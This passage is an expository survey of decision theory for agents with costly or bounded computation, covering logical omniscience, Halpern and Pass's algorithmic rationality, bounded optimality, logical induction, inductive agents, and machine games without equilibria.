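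*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) shows why a decision theory needs more than logically consistent states. An agent can take $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and otherwise holds $200. Suppose the digit is not 1. Then the box holds $200 in every consistent state, and a theory that uses only those states cannot distinguish the box from a sure $200. A sensible person who prefers the $100 must be allowing for an inconsistent state in which the box is empty.

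Lipman was still wary of simply adding impossible states to the standard theory, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences among all possible acts. Covering bets on the first 10,000 digits would take at least 100,000 states, and an agent meant to be limited would have to rank a far larger set of acts. It would also need sensible preferences after learning that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* $10 more than *c*, and *c* $10 more than *a*. It is also unclear which impossible states belong in the model, for example whether to include one where 200 × 1 is not 200. Lipman instead starts from consistent states and infers the impossible ones from the agent's choices.

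Halpern and Pass specify the probabilities directly, so the difficulties about ranking acts matter less for their model. The question of which states to include remains. Their model allows an agent to assign probability ½ to a state in which 100 is prime.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that forbidding only obvious mistakes still requires an agent that is certain of the axioms to be certain of every theorem. Suppose the agent never gives a statement more credence than it gives to an obvious consequence of that statement. A proof is a chain of obvious steps, so credence cannot fall from the first line to the last. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proves a similar result about the states themselves. If every state settles every sentence, removing the states that a single step of logic would refute removes all the impossible states.

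Elga and Rayo's solution gives the agent several probability functions, each coherent, for use in different situations. For example, someone who can spell "dreamt" may still be stuck on a crossword entry that ends in MT. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares impossible states with three other treatments of omniscience, and the four differ in what they can express once probabilities are added. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops omniscience and considers an agent that faces decision problems repeatedly.

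Impossible states let an agent learn mathematics the way it learns anything else, by ruling states out. *Impossible states at work* (Cozic 2005) has an example that can be read as follows. An agent is 75% sure that it is sunny, but only 37.5% sure that it is sunny or windy. These beliefs are incoherent because the agent gives probability ½ to an impossible state in which "sunny" is true and "sunny or windy" is false. When the agent learns that "sunny" implies "sunny or windy", it drops this state and doubles the probabilities of the rest. It is then 50% sure that it is sunny and 75% sure that it is sunny or windy, which is coherent.

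### Three biases

Halpern and Pass use the model to explain three habits that psychologists and economists have found in people's decisions.

People tend to give early evidence too much weight, and many ignore new evidence once they feel sure. Halpern and Pass attribute this *first-impression bias* to a small cost of absorbing each piece of evidence. For example, if the signals run 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, the guesser who stops at a lead of three reads only the first three and guesses 1, although the full sequence favours 0. Her rule is still the best available, because she had to decide whether to read the later signals before she knew what they were.

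*Belief polarisation* occurs when two people receive the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose Ann and Ben are guessing the same bit, at the same cost per signal. Ann has already seen one signal for 0, and Ben one for 1. The next signals are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. After two of them, Ann has seen three more signals for 0 than for 1, and she stops, 93% sure that the bit is 0. Ben reads all six, reaches a lead of three for 1, and is 93% sure that the bit is 1. If Ann had read all six, she would have leaned towards 1 as well, with 70% confidence.

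The third habit, *status quo bias*, is a tendency to stick with what one already has. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than newcomers did. One explanation they gave was that comparing plans takes effort. In Halpern and Pass's model, the program determines how many plans the professor analyses, and she may choose only one of those or keep her current plan.

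Suppose professors can choose between an old plan and a new one. Each plan is worth either 4 or 8 to a given professor, with equal probability, and analysing a plan costs 2.5. A professor who has the old plan already knows what it is worth to her. If it is worth 8, she has nothing to gain by switching. If it is worth 4, analysing the new plan would gain her ½ × 4 = 2 on average, which is less than the cost. So no established professor switches, though a quarter of them would be better off in the new plan. A newcomer has to analyse one plan to get any cover, and she stops there for the same reason. If newcomers pick at random which plan to analyse, half of them join the new plan.

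### Whether a cost function can fit anything

These explanations are simple, but they may be too easy to produce, an objection Halpern and Pass raise themselves. For any strategy that a computer can carry out, one can assign every other strategy a cost so high that this one is best. One could then "explain" whatever a person does by assuming that the alternatives have a high cost.

They reply that people do keep to strategies they know are not optimal, because changing is a bother, so the model describes real behaviour. They also say that restrictions on behaviour are meant to come from specific and natural costs, such as the cost of using memory, and not from the framework itself.

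The first reply establishes that switching costs exist, but a theorist could still choose their size after seeing the behaviour. The second reply is better, provided that the cost stays the same when something else changes. If the prize in the hidden-bit problem is four times as large and reading a signal costs the same, the best lead at which to stop rises from three to five. First-impression bias should therefore weaken as the stakes rise. This prediction can turn out to be wrong only if the reading cost is held fixed, because a theorist who could choose a new cost for each prize could fit any result.

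Halpern and Pass's treatment of status quo bias shows the danger of choosing computation costs to fit known findings. If a professor choosing among plans faces a fixed cost for each analysis, extra plans can't make it more attractive to stay put, because the professor can ignore them. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that in some cases the bias was stronger when there were more alternatives. Halpern and Pass explain this by adding an initial cost of starting the analysis, which grows with the number of alternatives. That cost is plausible, but they introduced it to fit the finding.

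A rival explanation of the first two biases involves no reading cost. The economist Andrea Wilson studied a finite automaton that has to judge which of two hypotheses is true. As Halpern and colleagues describe her result, the best such automaton arranges its states in a line from one hypothesis to the other. It moves towards a hypothesis only when it gets the strongest signal for it, and it very rarely leaves either end. Suppose two of these automata have five states, numbered 0 to 4, and one starts in state 1 and the other in state 2. A little early evidence moves the first into state 0, where it stays, and the second into state 1. When later evidence favours the other hypothesis, the second moves to state 4. The two have polarised, though both read all of the same evidence.

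The biases alone therefore can't establish that reading is costly, but an experiment could test the two explanations because they make different predictions. If a person finds reading costly, she stops looking at the evidence, and a larger prize should make her look for longer. If her memory is limited instead, she keeps looking but rarely changes her mind. A notepad would then help her, but a larger prize wouldn't change her best automaton. Halpern and colleagues write only that the complexity function "can presumably be tested experimentally", and *Algorithmic Rationality* ends with a call for experiments to measure the cost of computation.

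### What computational information is worth

The standard *value of information* is the increase in expected utility from learning something before acting. In an example from Halpern and Pass, a bond pays 1 for certain, while a stock pays 3 with probability ⅔ and −4 with probability ⅓. The stock has an expected utility of ⅔, so an investor should buy the bond. If she could learn the state first, she would buy the stock in the good state and the bond in the bad one, for an expected utility of ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1 = 7/3. The information is worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

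The *value of computational information* uses the same calculation, with programs in place of acts:

E[ sup E(*u*(*M*) | *q*) ] − sup E(*u*(*M*)).

Here *u*(*M*) is the utility of running program *M*, costs included, and *q* is what the agent learns. Each "sup" is the highest expected utility that the available programs reach or approach, since an infinite set of programs may have no best one. The first term averages over everything the agent might learn. Horvitz's related value of computation measures the benefit of computing for longer, rather than of being told something that changes which program is best.

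Choosing a program instead of an act gives the right value for the first 20 digits of the safe's 40-digit binary combination, which were worth nothing under the standard calculation. Without the digits, the agent's 2²⁰ trials have an expected payoff of 2⁻²⁰ × $1,000,000, or about $0.95. With them, the agent is sure to get the full $1,000,000, so the digits are worth about $999,999.

Each of the first twenty digits doubles the chance of success, so the first is worth 95 cents and the twentieth is worth $500,000. If the 2²⁰ trials are free, a twenty-first digit would be worth nothing, because the agent is already sure to open the safe.

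An algorithm's value depends in the same way on how well the agent could do without it. In Halpern and Pass's variant of the primality bet, the number is below 2⁴⁰, a right answer earns 10 and passing earns 1. Suppose also that a wrong answer loses 10 and that the agent knows no primality test. If all numbers are equally likely, about 3.7% are prime, so always answering "composite" earns about 9.25 on average, and a free, perfect test would add only 0.75. If primes and composites are equally likely, guessing earns 0 on average, so the agent passes and earns 1, and the same test would add 9.

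The formula assumes that the agent picks a new program after learning *q*. If it had to pick one beforehand, the program would take *q* as part of its input, and the computation needed to use *q* would reduce the agent's utility. The difference hardly matters for the safe, since 20 digits are quick to read, but it would matter if the information were a long technical manual.

### Conversations, faster computers and zero knowledge

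In a conversation, an agent can choose each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the agent earns 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. Without help, its expected payoff is 1. With seven yes-or-no questions, it can halve the range each time until it knows the number, since 2⁷ is 128. The conversation raises its expected payoff from 1 to 100, so it is worth 99.

Halpern and Pass define the *value of conversation* with an informant as the best expected utility any program can achieve by talking to the informant, minus the best any program can achieve with a silent partner. The agent chooses the program before the conversation, so the program has to handle every possible reply, and the computation it uses to work out what to send reduces the agent's utility.

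If computation were free, this would equal the value of the most informative transcript the agent could get. When computation is costly, it can be much lower. Suppose the informant multiplies two large primes, sends the product, and reveals the number only if the agent replies with the factors. The best transcript is worth 99. But if factoring is as hard as most computer scientists believe, obtaining that transcript may cost more than the prize, and the conversation is worth about 0.

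The *value of a speed-up* is how much a faster computer raises the agent's best expected utility. With a computer ten times as fast, the agent at the safe can try ten times as many combinations. Its expected payoff rises from $0.95 to $9.54, so the speed-up is worth about $8.58. The agent would need a computer 2²⁰ times as fast to do as well as it would with the 20 digits.

Halpern and Pass use speed-ups to describe *zero-knowledge proofs*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. In such a proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a prover can show that a number is the product of two primes without disclosing them.

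A standard textbook example uses square roots in arithmetic where only remainders after division by a fixed number, here 77, count. The prover claims that 23 has a square root and secretly knows one, 10, since 10² = 100 leaves remainder 23. She picks a random number, say 5, and sends its square, 25. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for her random number on heads, or for its product with the secret root on tails. On tails she sends 50, and he checks that 50² and 25 × 23 leave the same remainder, which is 36. If 23 had no root, she could not answer both questions correctly, so each round would expose her at least half the time. A false claim therefore has less than one chance in a million of surviving 20 rounds.

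The verifier learns nothing about the root, because he could have written such an exchange himself. He guesses that the coin will land tails, picks 50 as the final answer, and works backwards to find that the first message must be 25. If the coin lands heads, he starts again, so he needs two attempts per round on average. A *simulator* is a program that produces the verifier's side of the exchange without the prover's help. A proof is zero-knowledge if every strategy the verifier might use has an efficient simulator.

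Halpern and Pass proved that taking part in a zero-knowledge proof is worth no more to an agent than a speed-up large enough to cover the simulator's extra running time. If the simulator takes at most twice as long as the conversation, the conversation is worth no more than a computer twice as fast. This holds because an agent with the faster computer could run the simulator and then do whatever it would have done after the real conversation.

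The theorem assumes that the agent already knows the statement is true, so it concerns only what the proof adds beyond that knowledge. It also assumes that the agent never prefers to compute more, and that it knows what every program outputs and how much computation it uses. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is unsure whether the simulator works or how long it takes.

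## The cost of finding a program and of forming probabilities

In the primality bet, the best program divides by the primes up to 19 and earns 1.47 on average, against 1 for passing. To find that program, someone had to compare the gain from each further division with its cost of 0.05. If the player had to do this herself at a cost of more than 0.47, she would have done better to pass straight away.

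In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass say that players in their model incur no cost for computing which machine is best to use. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, they acknowledge that their model also leaves out the computation an agent needs to work out its probabilities and utilities, and takes both as given.

### The regress

According to an old argument, no theory can fully count the first of these costs. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, calls it a classic point in practical philosophy that Gilbert Ryle revived in 1949. The argument can be set out in four steps.

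1. Finding the best option takes computation, and computation is costly.
2. The search may cost more than it gains, so the agent has to decide whether and how to search.
3. That decision also has better and worse answers, and finding the best one is costly too.
4. So the agent has to decide how to make that decision, and the same reasoning applies again.

Suppose an hour of study would raise the value of a bet from 5 to 6 and costs 0.4, and each decision about whether to think costs 0.25. An agent that decides whether to study, and then studies, gains 1 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.35. If it first decides whether that decision is worth making, it gains 0.10. If it adds one more such decision, it ends up 0.15 worse off than if it had bet without thinking.

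A theorist can end the regress by stopping at some level, but must then justify the choice of level. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks why an agent that chooses acts imperfectly because doing better is costly would choose its decision procedure perfectly. A theorist can avoid this question by stipulating how the agent behaves, but the stipulation is arbitrary.

Simon treated optimising as one way of being rational, suited to some circumstances and not to others. Mongin goes further and argues, from a simple model of a firm's decision, that optimising is positively irrational in some circumstances. He grants that this result is sensitive to the model's assumptions.

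The weak point of the argument is the phrase "has to decide" in the second and fourth steps. People often start thinking, or stop, without having decided to. The guesser who reads signals until one answer leads by three never considers whether this is a good rule, though it serves her very well. The regress does rule out an agent that has justified every part of its own thinking by calculation. A theorist can respond by completing the hierarchy of decisions, by handing the calculation to someone else, or by counting it as part of the program.

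### Completing the hierarchy

Lipman takes the first course. In a version of his example, an agent can choose either $100 or a sum that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. These two options are level 0. The agent doesn't know whether the number is prime, and level 1 contains ways to find out, such as testing the number on a calculator. The agent may not know how long the test would take or whether the calculator can handle it, so level 2 contains options such as buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language. Each level contains ways to reduce uncertainty about the level below, but also introduces new uncertainty.

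Lipman asks whether the list of options is ever complete, meaning that it already contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those options. If so, no higher level is needed, and the theorist can assume that the agent takes whichever option looks best to it. The theorist builds the levels to describe everything the agent could do and how each option appears to it, and the agent doesn't work through them itself.

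The finite levels together make a complete list of procedures if each computation has finitely many possible results, each procedure has a limit on its number of steps, and each computation concerns only finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty. Each procedure then draws on only finitely many levels, so it appears somewhere on the list.

Without these limits the list can stay incomplete. A procedure might perform a computation about level 0, then one about level 1, and so on through every finite level. Such a procedure belongs to none of those levels, so the theorist has to add it at a new level above them all, which starts another series. Lipman proved that the process still ends if the theorist continues it far enough through the infinite numbers. It ends because the number of different courses a single procedure can take is bounded, and some levels are too high for any procedure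 within that bound to reach. The proof also needs a bound, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty one computation can concern.

Lipman concedes that his proof shows that a complete list exists but not how to construct it. He also concedes that the proof takes the agent's perceptions as given, though they may be badly wrong. He doesn't explain how an agent comes to see a problem as it does, but he thinks how the problem is laid out will matter. In his example, an agent has 45,000 strategies, and the one in row 2 is better than the one in row 1 whatever happens. The agent will probably notice this and avoid the first strategy. If the better strategy is in row 20,000 instead, the agent may well miss it.

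Two more limits bear on the regress. No procedure in the model can settle all the uncertainty about itself, so the agent always has some doubt left. The agent can also take any option without computation, and incurs a computational cost only when it evaluates options before choosing. The model therefore still assigns no cost to comparing the options as they first appear.

Lipman's result shows that a theorist can assume a limited agent chooses optimally without contradicting herself. It is little help in predicting what the agent will do, because suitable perceptions can make any choice optimal, just as suitable computation costs can. It also doesn't help an agent decide how long to think.

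### Leaving the calculation to a designer

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* moves the problem from the agent to whoever designs it. Russell and Subramanian argue that Good's type II rationality asks too much, because finding the best deliberation for a given decision is often harder than the decision. They ask instead for the best program that a given machine can run. A program is *bounded-optimal* if it is

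*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), taken over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run.

Here **E** is the set of environments the program might run in, with a probability for each, and *V* is the expected utility when *M* runs *l* in them.

Russell and Subramanian's first example is tournament chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but would lose on time. The memory holds 2²⁶ bits, so there are 2 to the power 2²⁶ possible programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected score against the opponents in question, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify it. Some program that fits on the machine therefore always meets their standard, whereas there may be none that plays perfectly.

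The best program can be found in a much simpler case, where a machine has three rules for choosing an act. Rule A takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, rule B takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and rule C takes 7 seconds for 0.7. With a known deadline, the machine should use the best rule that finishes in time. If each second instead reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount, it should use the rule with the highest value after that reduction.

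The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, and when it comes, the machine acts on the best answer it has. The program A-then-B has no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer worth 0.2 for the next 5, and an answer worth 0.5 for the last 3. Its expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other programs' values are calculated the same way.

| Program | Times at which rules finish (seconds) | Expected value |
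|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.16 |
| B | 5 | 0.25 |
| C | 7 | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| A, then C | 2, 9 | 0.21 |

The rule with the best answers finishes too late too often to be the best one to use. A machine running A-then-B only runs two rules in order. All the weighing of answer quality against lateness took place before it was switched on. Russell and Subramanian apply the method to an automatic mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter and send it to a bin before the next letter arrives and jams the machine.

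The definition leaves out the designer's effort. That is reasonable for a mail sorter. If finding a better program costs 1,000 and saves 0.01 per letter, the search pays for itself after 100,000 letters. It is less reasonable for a problem that comes up once, where the designer's effort may exceed any gain from the program. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that bounded-optimal agents are generally hard to design. Russell and Subramanian say that they have exhibited only very simple ones, and that the strict standard is probably hard to meet when there are many more programs to choose from.

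They therefore define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Write *kM* for a version of the machine that is *k* times as fast, and *V*\*(*l*, *M*, *n*) for the worst result of program *l* on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. Program *l* meets the standard if there are numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*) for every program *l*′ and every *n* above *n*₀.

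On hard enough problems, the program can match any rival if it runs on a faster machine. Computer scientists judge ordinary algorithms in much the same way when they ignore constant factors in running time.

Under the looser standard, a designer can write one program for many deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then for four, then for eight. With the three rules above, this means doing nothing, then A, then A again, then C. On a machine four times as fast, the program has an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment it does at least as well as A-then-B on the original machine, and the designer did not need to know how likely each deadline was. If time instead has a fixed cost and no deadline stops the program, she has to supply a level of quality at which it should stop, much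 as Simon's house seller sets an acceptable price.

The weakness of this standard is that the constant *k* can be very large. A program that needs a machine four times as fast is useful, but the definition also admits a program that needs one a billion times as fast. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with programs that meet the standard "unless *k* were enormous".

### Making deliberation part of the program

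Halpern and Pass suggest a third way to account for the missing costs, which is to have programs compute probabilities and utilities as well as acts. Since every step a program takes has a cost, the costs of these computations would then be counted too. They also cite Samuelson and Zeckhauser's remark that undertaking a careful analysis of the options is itself a decision.

This works when the agent is uncertain about how much thinking costs. Suppose that in the primality bet each division costs either 0.05 or 0.5, with equal probability, and the player can pay 0.1 to find out which. If a division costs 0.05, she should divide by the primes up to 19, which earns 1.47. If it costs 0.5, she should pass, which earns 1. A program that measures the cost and then chooses accordingly earns ½ × 1.47 + ½ × 1 − 0.1, or about 1.13. The best program that doesn't measure divides by 3 and then stops, and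 it earns about 1.06, so the player should choose the program that measures first.

Without such uncertainty, however, a program that works out what to do and then does it can never be best. Another program does the same thing without working it out, and so uses less computation. An agent that already knows what every program is worth will choose that one instead. Treating deliberation as part of the program therefore accounts for the thinking done after the agent chooses a program, but not for the thinking needed to choose it.

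Halpern and Pass also let a program's complexity measure the difficulty of finding it, since some algorithms are more obvious than others. If we subtracted 0.5 for the difficulty of discovering the program that divides up to 19, and dividing by 3 were obvious to anyone, dividing by 3 would be the better choice, at 1.28 against 0.97. But the theorist has to supply these numbers, and to do so she would need an account of how hard different programs are to find.

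They also mention that an agent might start with a set of probability functions and narrow it down by computing, or incur a cost to enlarge the set of programs it considers. They add that it is then unclear which decision is "optimal", because an agent without a single probability function has no single expected utility to maximise. One candidate is the act with the highest worst-case expected utility, but they leave the question open.

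### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Halpern and Pass's agent may give a mathematical falsehood a positive probability, which makes it incoherent by the usual standard.

The best-known argument for coherence is that a bookmaker can take money from an incoherent agent without risk. Suppose the player thinks there is a 2.9% chance that a certain 31-digit number is prime, and will pay up to $2.90 for a ticket worth $100 if it is. If the number is composite, anyone who sells her the ticket is bound to profit. But the seller can't know this without establishing that the number is composite, which the player could not do, so a seller with no more computing power than she has is making a bet.

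*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that estimates made with limited computation cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. Good called such estimates *dynamic probabilities* because they change as the agent thinks. ARCHES therefore criticises Halpern and Pass for using probability to describe the results of unfinished computations. The criticism is fair insofar as it concerns where the numbers come from. Impossible states allow a probability of 2.9%, but an agent with thousands of such estimates would need a lot of computation to make them all consistent.

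The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage's puzzle about the digit of π that same year, 1967. He proposed judging a person's probabilities by what is possible as far as she knows, rather than by what is logically possible. She may know one fact and know that it implies another, but until she draws the inference, she may treat the second as uncertain. Lipman credits Hacking with what appears to be the first discussion of the idea that thinking consists of ruling out states that were never really possible.

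Hacking's proposal permits Savage's bettor to be unsure of the digit, but it doesn't require her to give the ten possible digits equal probabilities. Until she calculated the digit, she could also be 90% sure, for no reason, that it is a 7. The proposal lacks a standard that a limited reasoner can meet and that still counts some estimates as bad.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed such a standard in 2016, under the name *logical induction*. They kept the bookmaker but limited his computing power.

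"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 for shares in mathematical sentences, and a share pays 1 if its sentence is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems, which settles some of the bets. A *trader* is a program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices, and its running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

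A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. For example, a trader exploits the reasoner if it never risks more than $10 and its winnings can grow forever, but not if it makes $5 from an early mistake and nothing afterwards. The reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trader exploits it.

Under this condition, the price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent, so the price of every theorem approaches 1. The reasoner also learns to recognise some theorems long before anyone proves them. If a fast program can write out an endless list of theorems, their prices on the days they are listed must approach 1, however long the proofs are, because otherwise a trader could keep buying them at a discount. If no fast program can predict remote digits of π better than chance, the price of "this digit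 is a 7" approaches 0.1. Unlike Hacking's standard, this condition rules out groundless confidence, at least in the long run.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it adds more traders from a list of all possible traders, then looks for prices at which those included so far cannot profit as a group. Such prices always exist, but the algorithm finds them by exhaustive search, which is far too slow for practical use. The guarantees concern only the long run, so the prices on any particular day may be poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory also sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task needs.

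### A similar test for choices

Oesterheld and colleagues report that an agent can't simply take its probabilities from logical induction and maximise expected utility, because it also needs to know what would happen if it took options that it doesn't take. Bets about those options are never settled, so mistakes about them can persist. One remedy is for the agent to choose at random now and then, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think that rationality should require this.

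They test the agent's choices directly instead. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, states an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions.

The first is that it doesn't overestimate. If its estimate in round *t* is *eₜ* and its reward is *rₜ*, the average of *eₜ* − *rₜ* must not stay above 0 in the long run.

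The second concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may go on ignoring such a hypothesis only if it has tried the hypothesis out and found it wanting. To try it out means to take the option it recommends. The hypothesis then builds up a record,

Σ (*rₜ* − *hₜ*), summed over the rounds in which the agent tried it,

where *hₜ* is the promised reward. If the hypothesis outbids the agent's estimate infinitely often, this record has to fall without limit.

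Suppose the agent chooses in each round between a remote binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1, and a sure payment. The sure payment is 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even rounds. Always taking the digit and always taking the sure payment both average 0.5 per round.

One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record never falls, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. A second hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the tests pay 0.5 on average and this hypothesis's record rises, so the agent can't ignore it forever either. The same is true for every promise below 0.5. The agent therefore has to estimate at least 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even ones, and since it mustn't overestimate, it has to earn an average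 of 0.55. It can do so only by taking the digit in odd rounds and the sure payment in even ones, with occasional exceptions.

The theory also covers problems in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this very problem and 0 if it chooses B. An omniscient agent that makes no random choices would know which option it was going to take. If it were going to take A, it would know that B gives more, and vice versa, so it could never choose the option it knows to be best. But an inductive agent learns to take A, because A always gives 0.5 and B gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

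Oesterheld and colleagues' agent holds an auction among hypotheses in every round. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays its bid, which is the reward it promised, and keeps the reward the agent actually gets. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so one that keeps earning less than it bids runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up without limit, so even one that keeps losing money can eventually bid again, but less and less often. In one version, the first hypothesis on the list gets 1/*n* in round *n*. If it spends its last 0.9 on a bid in round 1,000 and earns only 0.5, it can't bid 0.9 again until about round 1,490.

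This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges, but Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, except in trivial cases, no agent within a given time bound can meet the criterion for all hypotheses within that bound. In terms of the regress, whatever evaluates a set of procedures needs more computing time than the procedures do. Their criterion deducts nothing for the time the agent spends, so it is a theory of bounded computation, not costly computation. Like logical induction, it gives no guarantee about any single decision.

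### When two such agents meet

Oesterheld and colleagues also studied two of these agents playing a game against each other repeatedly. They proved that, in the long run, each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. They also proved a partial converse, that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than that amount, some pair of inductive agents will settle into that pattern, or into one as close to it as you like.

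In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the two firms, a firm that always sues gets at least −2. Steady cooperation gives each firm 0, so the theorem covers it. The theorem also covers a pattern in which firm 1 always cooperates and firm 2 sues half the time, which gives them −1.5 and 0.5. It even covers the firms suing each other in 99 years out of 100, so it allows for cooperation but does not predict it.

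Fear of retaliation, the usual explanation of cooperation in repeated games, can't explain it here, because the criterion asks each agent to maximise only its reward in the current round. To see what sustains cooperation instead, suppose a hypothesis recommends suing and promises slightly more than 0. Firm 1 has to test it from time to time. If firm 2 sues in a fraction *f* of those tests, firm 1's average reward from suing is 1 × (1 − *f*) − 2 × *f* = 1 − 3*f*. The hypothesis gets a bad record only if this average is below what it promised, so *f* has to be about one third or more. Firm 2, which otherwise cooperates almost always, must therefore tend to sue in the same rounds in which firm 1 tests the hypothesis.

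The theorem shows that pairs of agents with such matching experiments exist. If two firms experimented at unrelated times, each would usually find the other cooperating when it tried suing, and would learn that suing is the better move. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their agents with two standard learning rules that always lead to mutual defection in this game. They do not determine whether the frequencies of inductive agents' moves converge to an equilibrium.

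## Games between players who pay for computation

The inductive agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma lose nothing by computing, but Halpern and Pass model games in which computation can lower a player's utility. Each player chooses a program, as the single agent does in a computational decision problem. They call such a game a *Bayesian machine game* ("Bayesian" is the usual word for games with private information). It has the same parts as the one-agent problem, except that each of the *m* players has her own type, complexity function and utility function. Nature also has a type, which replaces the state and covers facts that no player knows.

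A program may toss coins, so its output and its complexity depend on its input and on the tosses it reads. Player *i*'s expected utility is

U*ᵢ*(*M*₁, …, *Mₘ*) = E[ u*ᵢ*(*t*, *a*, *c*) ],

where *t* lists all the types, *a* all the outputs and *c* all the complexities. The average is over types and coin tosses. A set of programs is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise her expected utility by switching to another program in 𝓜 while the others keep theirs. It is an *ε-equilibrium* if no player can gain more than ε by switching.

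Since *c* lists everyone's complexities, a player's payoff can depend on how long her rivals compute. Suppose two trading firms spot the same bargain. The firm with the faster program earns 10 from it, and each step costs a firm 0.1. A firm whose program takes 20 steps earns 10 − 2 = 8 if its rival's program takes 30, but loses 2 if its rival's takes 15.

The game is *common knowledge*, which means that all the players know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Game theorists usually assume this, but the assumption is much stronger here because each player must know what every program does on every input and what it costs every player to run. A trading firm, for example, would have to know a good deal about its rival's computers. As in the one-agent model, each player also finds her best program at no cost, and if she is unsure how long a program takes, she still needs a probability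 for each running time.

### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, but a machine game may have none. In Halpern and Pass's counterexample, two players play rock-paper-scissors for a stake of 1. Using a program that always makes the same move reduces a player's payoff by 1, and using a program that randomises reduces it by 2.

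If both players choose each move with probability one third, they break even on average before the charge for computation and each end up with −2 after it. A player who switches to "always rock" still breaks even on average before the charge, but ends up with −1. So the equilibrium of the standard game is no longer an equilibrium. The following argument rules out every other pair of programs.

1. Suppose player 1's program randomises. Its expected payoff is a weighted average of what its moves earn against player 2, so at least one of those moves earns no less than the average. A program that always makes that move costs 1 less, so player 1 should switch to it. The same argument applies to player 2, so neither program can randomise in equilibrium.
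2. Suppose each program always makes the same move. If the moves tie, either player can switch to the move that wins. If they don't tie, the loser can.

The argument works whenever the three fixed moves cost the same and randomising costs more, however small the difference. In Halpern and Pass's proof, the player chooses the move that beats her opponent's most likely move. That is enough when a fixed move costs 1 and randomising costs 2, but it is not always the best reply. Against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 35%, paper earns 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05, while rock earns 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. If randomising costs only slightly more than a fixed move, the proof needs the player to choose the best reply.

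Halpern and Pass point out that rock-paper-scissors has a world championship and strategy guides, and that the guides would be useless if champions chose each move with probability one third. They argue that players don't do this because randomising is costly. That cost does give players a reason not to mix evenly, but the game then has no equilibrium, so equilibrium analysis can't predict what they do instead.

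An equilibrium can fail to exist even without a direct charge for randomising. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the first 10,000 steps of computation are free, further steps are costly, and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. A player could toss the coin twice and play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, starting again on two tails. This gives each move a probability of exactly one third if she can keep tossing for as long as it takes, but she may need more than 10,000 steps.

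No other method of randomizing avoids the problem. A program that always stops within 10,000 tosses cannot play each move with probability exactly one third, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally likely sequences cannot be divided evenly among three moves. A program that sometimes runs longer has a positive expected cost, while some fixed move earns at least as much against the opponent and is free. In any equilibrium, both players would therefore use programs that stay within the free steps. Such a pair would also be an equilibrium of the standard game, but the only equilibrium of that game requires exact thirds, which these programs cannot produce.

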